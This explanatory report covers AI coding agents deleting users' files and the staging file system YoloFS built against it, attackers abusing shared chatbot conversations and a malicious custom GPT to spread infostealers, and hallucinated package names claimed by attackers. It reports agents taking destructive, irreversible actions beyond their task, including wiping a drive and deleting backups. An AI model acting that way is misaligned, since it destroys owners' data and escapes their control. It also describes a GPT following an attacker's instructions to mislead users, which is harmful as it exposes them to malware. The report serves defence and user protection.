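Requiring people to approve each deletion may not prevent these losses, because a permission prompt shows the text of a command, and the command's effect depends partly on things that aren't in the text. Claude's explanation to Davidov is an example. The same command can delete an empty folder, which does no harm, or a full one, which can destroy 15 years of photographs. Only looking inside the folder would have shown which it was.

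A command that doesn't appear to delete anything can still destroy files. In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. It then tried to move the files there one by one. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move can rename the file to the folder's name instead, and the next file moved then replaces it. All but one of the files were lost. A prompt asking the user to approve any of those moves would have looked the same whether or not the folder existed.

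A folder inside a project can be a link to another place on the disk. In one report, Claude Code followed such links while deleting some old project folders and permanently removed the user's Windows profile folders. Some approval prompts also leave out part of the command. One user found that Codex displayed only the first command in a chain.

Length is another obstacle. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it added several lines to check for errors and confirm the result. Its longest command in their tests was 330 characters. The extra lines are good programming practice, but they make the command harder to check. They also make it awkward to give standing permission, because a rule allowing only that exact text would never apply again, and a rule allowing the program would let it change any file.

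A plain-language description of the command would not have saved the Davidovs' photographs. If Cowork had asked to "remove an empty folder", the description would have matched what it meant to do but been wrong about what was on the disk. Automatic filters that look for dangerous words can also miss a harmful command, because many programs can delete a file and an allowed program can do damage when given a different target. The study found such filters at fault in 52 reports.

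### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues propose checking a command's effects instead. Every command that acts on a file has to go through the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and keeps track of files. They built an experimental file system called YoloFS, named after "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without approval. It sits between the agent and the real files and has three mechanisms.

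**Staging** keeps the agent's changes apart from the originals. When a command creates or edits a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent, which hides it from the agent but leaves it on the disk. When a command renames a folder, YoloFS updates its record of where the contents are, without copying them.

When the agent finishes, YoloFS compares its version of the disk with the real one and lists every file added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can accept the changes, discard them, or leave them for later. The real files change only if the user accepts, and the agent can't accept its own work. If such a system had been protecting Davidov's wife's desktop, the list would have shown tens of thousands of deleted photographs before any were gone.

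**Snapshots** let the agent undo individual commands. A single list of changes at the end of a long session mixes the effects of every command, and discarding it would throw away the good work with the bad. YoloFS therefore records a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try another way. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned version in case going back was a mistake. Snapshots would have suited the Cowork accident, where the agent recognized the error itself but could not reverse it.

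**Permissions** are for actions that cannot be undone, especially reading a secret. The user sets rules for files and folders, not for commands. YoloFS can allow all access to a folder, forbid it, ask each time, allow reading only, or allow reading but ask before any change. A folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. When a command tries to do something that requires the user's approval, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the file's location, the operation and the program involved. If the user doesn't answer, YoloFS refuses the operation.

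Suppose an agent builds a program that depends on a malicious package, and the package tries to read the user's SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. An ordinary prompt would show a routine build command, while YoloFS would show a prompt about reading the key. The YoloFS prompt is much better, but an ordinary user would still have to know what an SSH key is. They could answer a prompt about deleting a folder called "photos" without that kind of technical knowledge.

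### How well YoloFS worked

The researchers gave agents 11 small programming projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive side effect. For example, a tool for checking code also deleted source files, and an installation script reset the project's settings. In some projects the agent could have found the danger by reading a short script, but in three it was hidden in a compiled program. The researchers did not tell the agents to look for damage.

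They also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, to see whether YoloFS interfered with them. A program acted as the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" where possible.

| Setup | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | Average user interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | agent undid 8; 3 held for the user | 99% | 0.4 |
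| Claude Code | 10 failed; 1 asked the user | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 10 failed; 1 asked the user | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 9 failed; command did not run in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex's row looks more reassuring than it should, because its permission request did not reveal the danger. The request was to run the command outside the sandbox so that Codex could finish the task. A user with no reason for suspicion would probably agree.

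With YoloFS, Claude tended to notice damage that didn't fit the task. When the code checker deleted two files, Claude judged this unusual for such a tool and returned to an earlier state. In the three cases it missed, the damage looked like part of the task. One command copied a project elsewhere and deleted the original source folder, which Claude took for normal behavior. In the other two, a program overwrote the user's settings during an installation or a repair, and Claude found the new settings reasonable.

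Tidying a desktop is more like those three cases than like checking code, because the task is to move and remove files. An agent reviewing a list of deleted files might therefore see nothing odd. The protection then depends on the person reading the list, and nobody has tested how well people do that. They would have trouble overlooking 27,000 deleted photographs but could easily miss one lost folder among hundreds of renamed files. People could also develop the approval fatigue seen with permission prompts, although one review at the end of a session is much less tiring than dozens of interruptions.

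The tests have other limits. The projects contained at most 41 lines of code, and each routine task was a single step. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may detect more without help. YoloFS runs only on Linux, so the photographer, who was on Windows, and the Davidovs, who were on a Mac, could not have used it. The results are good evidence that showing an agent the effects of its commands can help it correct mistakes, but weaker evidence about how much this would protect a person at home.

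No file system can undo all the harm an agent can do. YoloFS can block an agent from reading a password, but if the user allows the read, nothing can erase what the agent or an attacker has learned. YoloFS also can't recall an email, reverse a payment or restore a database on another company's computers. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such services should offer similar ways to undo an agent's actions.

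### What ordinary backups can and cannot do

People without an experimental file system can still back up their files. For an ordinary user, a backup is probably the most useful protection against deletion, because it doesn't depend on understanding a command or reading a list when the files are at risk. It also works whether the loss was caused by an AI, a failing disk or the owner. However, it restores only what existed when the backup was made, so later work is lost.

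The copy has to be a real backup rather than synchronized cloud storage, which is designed to make every device match and so copies deletions as well as additions. That is why the Davidovs' photographs also vanished from iCloud. They were saved by a grace period. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* says that users can recover files for 30 days unless they have permanently removed them. *How to Recover Deleted Files from iCloud Drive on iPhone and iPad*, a tip on Apple's community site, calls this a safety net rather than a long-term backup.

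Thirty days is enough for someone who notices the loss at once, as most people in the 290 reports did, but it may not be enough for the 10% who noticed later. Overwritten files are a particular risk because their name and icon stay the same, and the owner may not open the document for months. By then, a backup that keeps only the latest version will have replaced the good copy with the damaged one, so only a backup that keeps older versions will help.

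Synchronized copies can limit the loss. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Antigravity wiped the C: drive of a Windows laptop on 21 July 2026 after being asked to delete the folders from one session and start again. The user first called the loss irreversible but later said that cloud copies had restored most of the files. Reinstalling Windows took days. The user was also inconsistent about approval, first blaming automatic execution and then describing how a tool that keeps asking and keeps working "conditions the user to click 'approve.'"

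A backup is also no use if the agent can delete it. Tom's Hardware reported that a developer's agent deleted the systems behind two websites, including a database with two and a half years of records. It also deleted the saved copies the developer had counted on as backups. Amazon, which hosted the data, helped restore it within about a day. Home users run the same risk if they leave a backup drive plugged in while an agent has broad access to the computer.

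The agent also shouldn't make the only backup. *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users' folders!* (Rocky, 2026) relays a Reddit user's report that Claude deleted an entire user folder when asked to back it up. This is a single unconfirmed story from a minor outlet, but the precaution takes little effort. Both the photographer and the Davidovs could have recovered their files from a copy on a separate drive, made with the computer's own backup program and unplugged before the agent started.

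Backups don't protect against leaks, which made up 17% of the harm in the study. Someone whose agent has exposed a password can restore every file and still be at risk until they change the password.

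## Shared chatbot conversations used to spread malware

In early December 2025, a Mac owner searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS", opened what looked like ChatGPT's answer, and pasted a command from it into Terminal. The command installed an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to an attacker. Huntress, the security company that investigated the infection, describes it in the report *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*.

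### From the search to the stolen passwords

Two results appeared above the ordinary ones, one linking to a conversation with ChatGPT and the other to a conversation with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The victim chose the ChatGPT result. The page was on OpenAI's own site, but a stranger had published their own conversation there using ChatGPT's Share feature, which gives a conversation a web address that anyone can open.

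The conversation had numbered steps and a command set apart in its own box. It included assurances that the command "safely removes" data and "does not touch your personal data". The victim read the instructions, saw nothing alarming, and ran the command.

The command fetched a script from the attacker's server, and the script prompted for the "System Password" with a text prompt in the terminal instead of a Mac's usual password window. The `sudo` command, the normal way to get administrator rights, also uses a text prompt, so even someone who knew a little about commands could have found the request unremarkable.

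The script used the password to take full control of the Mac and install AMOS (Atomic macOS Stealer). AMOS searched for cryptocurrency wallets and for passwords saved in browsers and the Keychain. It also replaced two wallet apps, if they were installed, with fakes that prompted the owner to enter the wallet's recovery phrase, which is enough to empty a wallet. AMOS ran again each time the Mac restarted. This malware is common. Sophos, another security company, says it accounted for almost 40% of its Mac protection updates in 2025.

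Huntress got similar results from other everyday searches, such as "free up storage on Mac". These are questions that ordinary users ask.

### Why nothing looked wrong

The web address was genuine, so checking it for misspellings would not have helped. It showed who hosted the page but not who had shaped the text. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat*, which describes a similar campaign, notes that criminals have long used Dropbox and Google Docs in the same way. The ChatGPT page that Kaspersky examined had one clue, a line above the conversation identifying it as a copy of an exchange between ChatGPT and "anonymous". A careful reader could work out that a stranger had written the questions, but the line did not warn that the stranger might be dangerous.

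Their position at the top of Google also made the results look trustworthy, but it is unclear how they got there. Huntress calls them "highly ranked" and blames manipulation of the search rankings, while Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) and AppleInsider describe them as ads. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped letting Google list shared conversations that August, after privacy complaints. That makes ads somewhat more likely, but Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* (2026) still describes shared conversations as pages that search engines can list. In Kaspersky's case, the link was a paid ad.

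The instructions also resembled real help. Chatbots often answer questions about Macs with a Terminal command, so the victim would have expected one. This case seems to support Howard Oakley's fear that such answers make people easier to defraud, though one victim doesn't prove him right.

Finally, the victim did not have to download and open an app. Macs have a built-in check called Gatekeeper, which can warn users about apps from unknown sources. Someone tricked into downloading a fake app often has to override that warning, which gives them a chance to reconsider. Gatekeeper does not inspect commands entered in Terminal, so the victim did not get that chance. Apple's warning when a user pastes a command into Terminal is meant to address this gap.

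### How this differs from ordinary ClickFix

ClickFix usually starts with a web page that shows a fake security check and tells visitors to paste a command to prove they are human. Sophos' *進化する悪意*, the Japanese edition of a March 2026 report on Mac infostealers, says ClickFix used to target mainly Windows users and warns that login methods designed to resist phishing don't stop it.

Security companies disagree about whether attacks using shared conversations are ClickFix. Huntress wrote that the December infection was not, but later called the instructions "ClickFix-like". Kaspersky calls the case it reported a variation of ClickFix. In that case, people searching for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, found a shared ChatGPT conversation with installation instructions. The command in those instructions installed AMOS, which also copied documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders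 and let the attackers control the Mac remotely.

What the victim has to believe matters more than what the attack is called. People can learn to recognize a fake security check because it asks them to run a command, which no real check requires. The same request isn't suspicious in itself when it appears in a guide to cleaning a disk or installing a program, since a real guide may well include a command.

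Microsoft found criminals also posting the same kind of disk-space advice on blogs and other sites that carry users' content, so the fraud doesn't depend on chatbots. Using a chatbot adds a trusted brand and a familiar format.

### An attacker's conversation, not a chatbot's mistake

An attacker got ChatGPT to produce instructions containing the malicious command and published the result, which reached a victim who had not asked ChatGPT anything. The faulty malware checks that ChatGPT gave Oakley, by contrast, were the chatbot's own errors.

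A more accurate chatbot would not necessarily have protected the victim, who was reading a conversation that had already been written. Typing the question into a new ChatGPT conversation would have avoided the attacker's text, although the answer could still have contained an ordinary mistake. The security firm Kroll asked ChatGPT why it had given such a malicious response, and it replied that it would never normally do so. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's description of its own behavior can be wrong, but it fits the other signs that someone had deliberately steered the conversation.

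### Claude pages and a fake ChatGPT model

In 2026, attackers used the same approach with Anthropic's Claude. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes one operation that bought Google ads aimed at people looking for AI tools or help with a Mac. Trend Micro counted 106 malicious hostnames (website addresses) in six waves. It says the operation lasted seven weeks, but its data cover nearly ten, from 8 April to 14 June.

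In the first four waves, the attackers mostly used imitation download pages. Of the 106 hostnames, 92 were on GitLab Pages, a free service for publishing websites. On 6 May the attackers began sending people to shared Claude conversations, some of which posed as guides from Apple Support. Trend Micro found at least 45 such conversations in the fifth wave and 61 in the sixth. The command in these conversations installed MacSync, another infostealer.

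About 83% of the visits came through pages about AI development tools, so many of the visitors were probably programmers. Programmers were not necessarily safer, since they are used to installing tools by pasting a command. The operation also advertised Mac cleaning and repair pages, which would have attracted a more general audience.

Attackers also misused Claude artifacts, which are small pages or apps that Claude creates and a user can publish. In July 2026, people searching Bing for the Claude desktop app reached an artifact that imitated its download page. The button led to another site and a remote-access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control the computer. These victims downloaded a file instead of pasting a command, but they trusted the page for the same reason. Anthropic labels the content of every artifact "user-generated and unverified", according to Huntress.

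Another fraud put a fake outage notice on a real ChatGPT page and urged visitors to download a desktop app. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* reports that the buttons "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT" showed that a user had made the notice. Someone who had never shared anything from ChatGPT probably wouldn't know what those buttons meant.

In September 2026 attackers also built a chatbot that could reply to victims. It was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own instructions and share. The attackers called it "Plus 5.6", which sounded like an official model, and some people reached it through a sponsored Google result for "chatgpt". *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it gave essentially the same reply to anything a user typed: ChatGPT was having trouble, and a "backup domain"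 was available.

The link opened a page on Google Sites that looked like a security check from Cloudflare, a company whose checks appear on many websites. The page asked the visitor to copy a command and paste it into Windows. Doing so started a chain of downloads that ended with a remote-access trojan, which let the attacker view the screen, search files, and use the webcam and microphone.

"Plus 5.6" falls between a published conversation and an AI error. The victims talked to a chatbot, but it was following the attacker's instructions, so asking it whether the backup page was safe would have been useless.

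### What the reports could count

None of the reports gives a total number of victims. They count different things, and most of the figures are a better measure of how many people saw the trap than of how many fell into it.

| Campaign | Measure | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Disk-space conversations, December 2025 | infections described | 1 |
| ChatGPT conversations leading to fake GitHub pages, December 2025 | clicks on "copy" | 18,100 by 18 December |
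| Claude artifact, early 2026 | page views | more than 15,600 |
| Ads for AI tools and Mac help, April–June 2026 | visits | 2,530 |
| Claude artifact, July 2026 | organizations affected | more than 29 |
| "Plus 5.6", September 2026 | incidents linked to the Google Sites page | at least 40 |

Clicks on the "copy" button beside a malicious command are the best evidence of how many people came close to running one. Sophos studied a campaign in which shared ChatGPT conversations, such as a guide to cleaning up a Mac, sent readers to pages imitating GitHub. Sophos was able to read the attackers' own counter of these clicks, which was meant to ignore repeats from the same internet address. The total rose from 3,512 on 15 December to 18,100 three days later.

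Sophos stresses that a click on "copy" does not mean a computer was infected. Some people may have changed their minds before pasting, and some clicks may have come from researchers. But most people who copy an installation command presumably intend to use it. Sophos does not say how many visitors left without copying anything, so the share of people who were fooled can't be calculated from the number of clicks.

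Trend Micro appears to be counting visits when it reports "over 2,000 victims". It attributes 30.5% of the traffic to Taiwan, which is 772 of the 2,530 visits in the six waves, and it uses the same counts for its figures on victims by region. Only about a quarter of the visits came in the last two waves, when the attackers were using Claude conversations. Trend Micro does not say how many visitors ran the command.

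The early 2026 figure is also a count of views, which Rescana's *Claude LLM Artifacts Exploited to Distribute Mac Infostealer Malware* takes from the security firm Moonlock Lab. For the July artifact, Huntress counted more than 29 affected organizations, and TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* gives more than 7,000 views. These two figures can't be used to calculate an infection rate, because one organization can have many victims and Huntress would not have seen every infection.

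*Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) refers to at least 40 infections related to the campaign involving "Plus 5.6". *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Huntress as saying that it had responded to at least 40 incidents involving the Google Sites page and confirmed that two of them came through a custom GPT. The other victims may have found the page another way.

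### What the companies did

OpenAI removed "Plus 5.6" by 25 September, after Huntress reported it. Huntress found a second custom GPT from the same campaign two days later. The second GPT was still online when Zorz checked, but it no longer led to the malicious page. OpenAI had earlier decided to keep shared conversations out of Google's listings in response to privacy complaints, but that would not stop anyone from buying an ad for a shared conversation.

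After Trend Micro contacted Anthropic, the company banned the accounts behind the shared Claude conversations and disabled the conversations. It also said it was adding more protections against abuse of the sharing feature. Anthropic removed the July artifact too, but Huntress kept seeing infections through August from the outside site that supplied the malware.

These removals help, but they come after people have visited the page, and attackers can easily replace it. Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026) dates the first public report of the Claude conversations to 10 May. Trend Micro was still recording visits to such conversations on 14 June.

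Huntress does not mention any response from xAI or Google in its accounts of the December campaign. Trend Micro recommends that Google apply stricter checks to ads that lead to shared conversations, and that Anthropic look for conversations that contain terminal commands and receive visitors from paid ads. The second idea seems particularly promising because few people have an honest reason to pay for an ad that sends strangers to a chatbot conversation containing a command. A company could therefore hold such a page for review without first proving that the command is harmful.

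### Whether the usual advice helps

The simplest advice is never to paste a command to pass a security check. Huntress says no legitimate website asks for this, and users can follow the rule without understanding the command. The rule would have stopped the last step of the "Plus 5.6" attack, but it would not have helped the person clearing disk space, who saw no security check.

Kaspersky goes further and advises people not to follow instructions to run commands from any website, message, document or chat. This covers the December case, but it also rules out a good deal of legitimate software, so technical staff can't follow it. In SC Media's *ClickFix campaigns target macOS users via MacSync infostealer*, Michael Bell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that dozens of programmers' tools are installed by pasting a command.

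Most ordinary users could, because they rarely need those tools. They would lose some of the help chatbots offer, but they could ask the chatbot for a way to do the job through menus. A Mac's storage settings, for example, show what is filling the disk and let the user delete some of it.

To avoid malicious search results, Trend Micro tells people to go directly to a product's official website instead of clicking an ad, and Huntress suggests an ad blocker. Both would help someone who wants to install Claude or ChatGPT. They do less for someone looking for a way to free up disk space, who has no particular website in mind, and an ad blocker doesn't block a malicious page that ranks at the top of the ordinary results.

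Huntress also advises users to be suspicious of any tool that asks for a password if they do not fully understand the tool. In Kaspersky's case, the script downloaded the infostealer only after receiving the correct password, so closing the window at the password prompt would have prevented the theft. However, the script kept asking until it got the correct password, and a person who already trusts the instructions may think they mistyped it.

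Kaspersky recommends that people who can't judge a command themselves ask someone knowledgeable. It also suggests pasting the command into a chatbot and asking what it does and whether it is dangerous. Kaspersky says ChatGPT "typically handles this task fairly well" and supports this with one screenshot, in which ChatGPT warns against following the malicious instructions. The screenshot shows that the method can work, but not how often a chatbot misses a harmful command or flags a safe one as dangerous.

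A chatbot should do reasonably well at checking a pasted command. Commands that download a script and immediately run it follow a recognizable pattern, which a chatbot can explain to someone who has never seen it. Anthropic's auto mode, which also relies on a model's judgment, caught most of the commands planted in the company's experiment. But it was judging an agent's actions during a coding task, so its success rate can't be applied to a chatbot checking a single pasted line.

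The check is also limited because the pasted line in these attacks mainly fetches a script from elsewhere, and the harmful instructions are in that script. Unless the chatbot can read the script, it has to judge by the web address and the form of the command, and many legitimate installers use the same form. A warning is therefore a good reason to stop, but an answer that the command looks fine is much weaker evidence that the command is safe.

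The person should also ask in a new conversation with the ordinary chatbot, because in a continued copy of the shared conversation the attacker's text could influence the answer. A bigger problem is that the December victim had little reason to ask at all, since as far as they could tell, the command had come from ChatGPT.

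## Software packages that AI models invent

When an AI model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malware under the invented name, and anyone who then follows the AI's advice installs it. The attacker doesn't have to write the bad advice or get people to read it, as the criminals behind the shared conversations did.

### Why installing a package can run a stranger's code

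A package is ready-made code for a common job, such as reading PDF files or drawing charts. Python programs mostly use packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programs use packages from npm. Typing `pip install` or `npm install` followed by a package's name downloads that package and any others it depends on. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).

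Installing a package can run code as well as save files. Many npm packages include install scripts, which npm ran automatically until July 2026. GitHub, which runs npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues point out in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) that installing a Python package can also run a stranger's code. If a package has no install script, its code runs when the user's own program loads it. Either way, the code has the same permissions as any command the user runs, so it can read their documents and saved passwords.

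An install command for a malicious package looks like one for a good package, and if an agent installs packages without asking, the user may not see the package's name.

When an AI model recommends a package that doesn't exist, researchers call it a package hallucination. The mistake does little harm by itself. In *npx Confusion*, Charlie Eriksen describes following some software's documentation and running a command that named an unregistered package. The command failed with a "Not Found" error because there was nothing to install. If someone had registered the name, the installer would have asked "Ok to proceed?", and Eriksen admits that the answer would have been yes.

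The danger begins when someone registers a package under the invented name. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for doing this deliberately, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The term combines "slop", meaning poor AI output, with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspelled names of popular packages.

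### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues carried out the first large measurement of invented packages and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

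Code often refers to a package by another name, which makes it hard to tell which packages the code needs. The image package `opencv-python`, for example, appears in code as `cv2`. The researchers therefore collected any install commands in the models' answers, and also asked each model for package names twice, once by showing it its own code and once by repeating the original task. They compared the names with lists of everything on PyPI and npm in January 2024 and counted any missing name as invented. An invented name that an attacker had already registered would be counted as real, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

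On average, the three commercial models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while the 13 open models invented 21.7%. Together the models invented 205,474 different package names. The combined rate of 19.7% still appears in headlines, such as Churchill's *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (2026), but it mostly reflects open models from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to current chatbots.

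An attacker needs package names that models invent repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can run the same test and register only the names that recur. However, 81% of the names were each invented by only one of the 16 models.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November 2026 Churilov checked the names again, this time against the live registries, and published corrected results:

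| | Earlier versions | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented share of all package mentions, by model | 4.62–6.10% | 3.63–5.02% |
| Names that all five models invented | 127 | 104 |
| Shared names that an outsider could register | 53 | no new estimate |

The earlier versions used outdated registry lists from 2025. They also counted some correct code as wrong because it called a real package by another name, such as `cv2`.

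Between 2.15% and 3.39% of answers contained an invented package name, depending on the model, so someone who asks for 100 pieces of code should expect two or three. This is only a rough guide for ordinary users, because the prompts were programmers' questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on package descriptions. The Stack Overflow questions produced fewer invented names, so the wording of a request matters.

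The best of the five models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had in the earlier study (3.59%), while DeepSeek, the only open model, had caught up with the commercial ones. Small differences between the two studies mean little because Churilov took names directly from the code and install commands, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. Churilov did not test agents that can look up names, which may do better.

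Small models that people run on their own computers may invent package names more often. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found rates of 0 to 10% on routine coding tasks, but 40 to 73% on prompts designed to draw out invented names.

A user can also prompt the mistake by asking about a package that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a case in which a user on a deadline asked for help with a nonexistent npm package, and 16 of 17 models went along with it. One of them supplied an install command, an example and a security tip. Another model, asked about a different nonexistent package, attributed it to Microsoft. Someone who half remembers a package name from a video could easily ask such a question, and would find the detailed answer convincing.

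### Why shared names matter more than the average

An average of 4% or 5% doesn't show how often each invented name recurs, and a name that appears only once is of little use to an attacker. Churilov found many names that appeared once and a few that appeared constantly. The 104 shared names were less than 5% of the 2,282 different names that the models invented, but they accounted for 42% of all the times a model used an invented name.

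An attacker who registers a name that all five models invent can also attack users of all five, without knowing which chatbot anyone uses. Churilov suspects that the models learn the same wrong names from the same tutorials and documentation, or apply familiar naming patterns too widely. If so, a company that improves its own model protects only its own users.

Not all of these names are available to register. In spring 2026, PyPI's security team and Socket, a company that checks packages for malware, reviewed the earlier list. They found that an outsider could register 41 of the PyPI names and 12 of the npm names, 53 in total. The 12 npm names are all on the corrected list, but PyPI did not say which 41 names were available, so Churilov could not update the total.

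Churilov accidentally posted the list online the day after sending it to the reviewers, and it stayed there for six months. This made it possible to test whether attackers would use it. By 7 November, someone had registered one of the 104 names on the corrected list and 24 of the other 2,178 invented names, about 1% in each case. The similar rates are only mildly reassuring, because the main comparison was too small to detect a rise to less than about 10%.

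### Two names that researchers claimed first

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security found that AI models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, makes a real tool by that name, but people install it under a different name. Lanyado registered the unused package name and uploaded an empty package. He also uploaded an empty package with a nonsense name to help show how many downloads came from automatic scanners. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of `huggingface-cli` in three months.

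The 30,000 downloads don't measure how many people followed a chatbot's advice, because automated systems can download the same package repeatedly. Alibaba also recommended the package in the instructions for one of its research projects, so some people probably got the name there. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 and cautions that the cause of the downloads is unclear. Still, if the package had been malicious, even a small fraction of those downloads would have given an attacker access to many computers.

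The other demonstration began with skills, which are instruction files for AI agents. In October 2025 someone added 47 AI-written skills to a public project on GitHub. At least two contained instructions to run an npm package called `react-codeshift`, which did not exist. An AI had apparently merged the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Other people copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese. The name appeared in 237 projects by the time Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, registered it on 14 January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces all of them to the original 47 skills.

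The empty package got about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from scanners and registry copies, and then between one and four a day. Downloads of an unused name normally stop after the first day, so Eriksen attributes the later ones to agents following the skills. This is plausible, but download counts don't identify who or what downloaded the package. None of the projects was major, and nobody came to harm. But because the name was already in the skills, an agent could have found it there and run the package even if its model was too accurate to invent the name itself.

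An experiment from September 2026 gives stronger evidence that agents install packages under previously unclaimed names, because its packages contacted the researchers when they ran. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers at an Israeli start-up searched 6,214 websites of large companies and defense contractors for documentation written for AI agents, and found 120 sites with files pointing to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers claimed a handful of these names. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had run one of their packages, and a few dozen more responses followed. Coding agents, including Claude and Codex, had started some of the installations. These names came from the companies' own documentation, but an agent could install a package under an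 AI-invented name in the same way.

Kovacs reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (2026) that other researchers used invented names to run code through popular AI assistants in July 2026. The researchers called this method "HalluSquatting".

### Confirmed malware, but no confirmed victim

Attackers have published malware under names that AI models recommend. Of the 25 newly registered names in Churilov's study, one carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the study, even though the registries had already taken the malware down.

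This doesn't prove that the attackers chose those names because of AI. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`, whose name shortens that of a real package, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. The malicious package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. An AI could easily shorten the name this way, but so could a person, and Durnas acknowledges that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended.

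Loupia (2026) reports in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. The packages installed a remote-access trojan and an infostealer on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Their names looked like ones an AI might invent, but that alone doesn't show that any model had recommended them.

Churchill recounts second-hand the closest case to a complete attack. A coding agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn, but the agent had invented the name, and an attacker had already registered it and published malware under it. The firm requires a manual check of every package an AI suggests, and the engineer did not install this one after seeing that the project was only a few days old and had almost no downloads.

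None of these accounts identifies a person or company that was harmed because an AI invented a package name. Some victims may be unknown, since people whose passwords are stolen can rarely trace the theft to one package, and ordinary users may not know that a package was installed.

Churilov's figures suggest that AI answers rarely contain an invented package name that someone has registered. If 2% to 3% of answers contain an invented name, and someone registers about 1% of those names within six months, roughly three answers in 10,000 would contain one of the registered names. Many of those packages may be harmless. But this estimate assumes that people register names at random, and an attacker would choose the ones that models repeat most often.

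### Which protections work without the user doing anything

| Protection | Does an ordinary user get it automatically? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Not found" error | Yes | Stops once someone registers the name |
| Registry rules about names | Yes | Many invented names are still available |
| Removal of known malware | Yes | Someone has to find the malware first |
| Blocking of install scripts | Yes, with npm 12 or later | Code can still run when a program loads the package |
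| Waiting period for new packages | With pnpm, but not with npm | An attacker can wait too |
| Check of the publisher and history | No | Takes knowledge and judgment |

Registries already refuse some names. npm rejects names too similar to existing ones. It also lets organizations reserve a prefix that only they can use, which rules out four of the 104 shared names. Under PyPI's rules, outsiders could register only 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names on Churilov's earlier list. But rules about similar names can't catch every invented name. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 13.4% of invented Python names were within two characters of a real one.

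When npm finds malware in a package, it can replace the package with a harmless placeholder, which stops others from publishing under that name. This protects anyone who installs the package afterwards, even if they have never heard of npm, but not people who installed it earlier.

Version 12 of npm, released on 8 July 2026, stopped running the install scripts of downloaded packages unless the user allows them (Gooding, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026)). People with an older version don't have this protection, and the change doesn't affect Python. It also wouldn't have stopped the August campaign, because that malware ran when a program loaded the package. Blocking install scripts would have made little difference for `react-codeshift` either, because its command downloads a package and runs it immediately.

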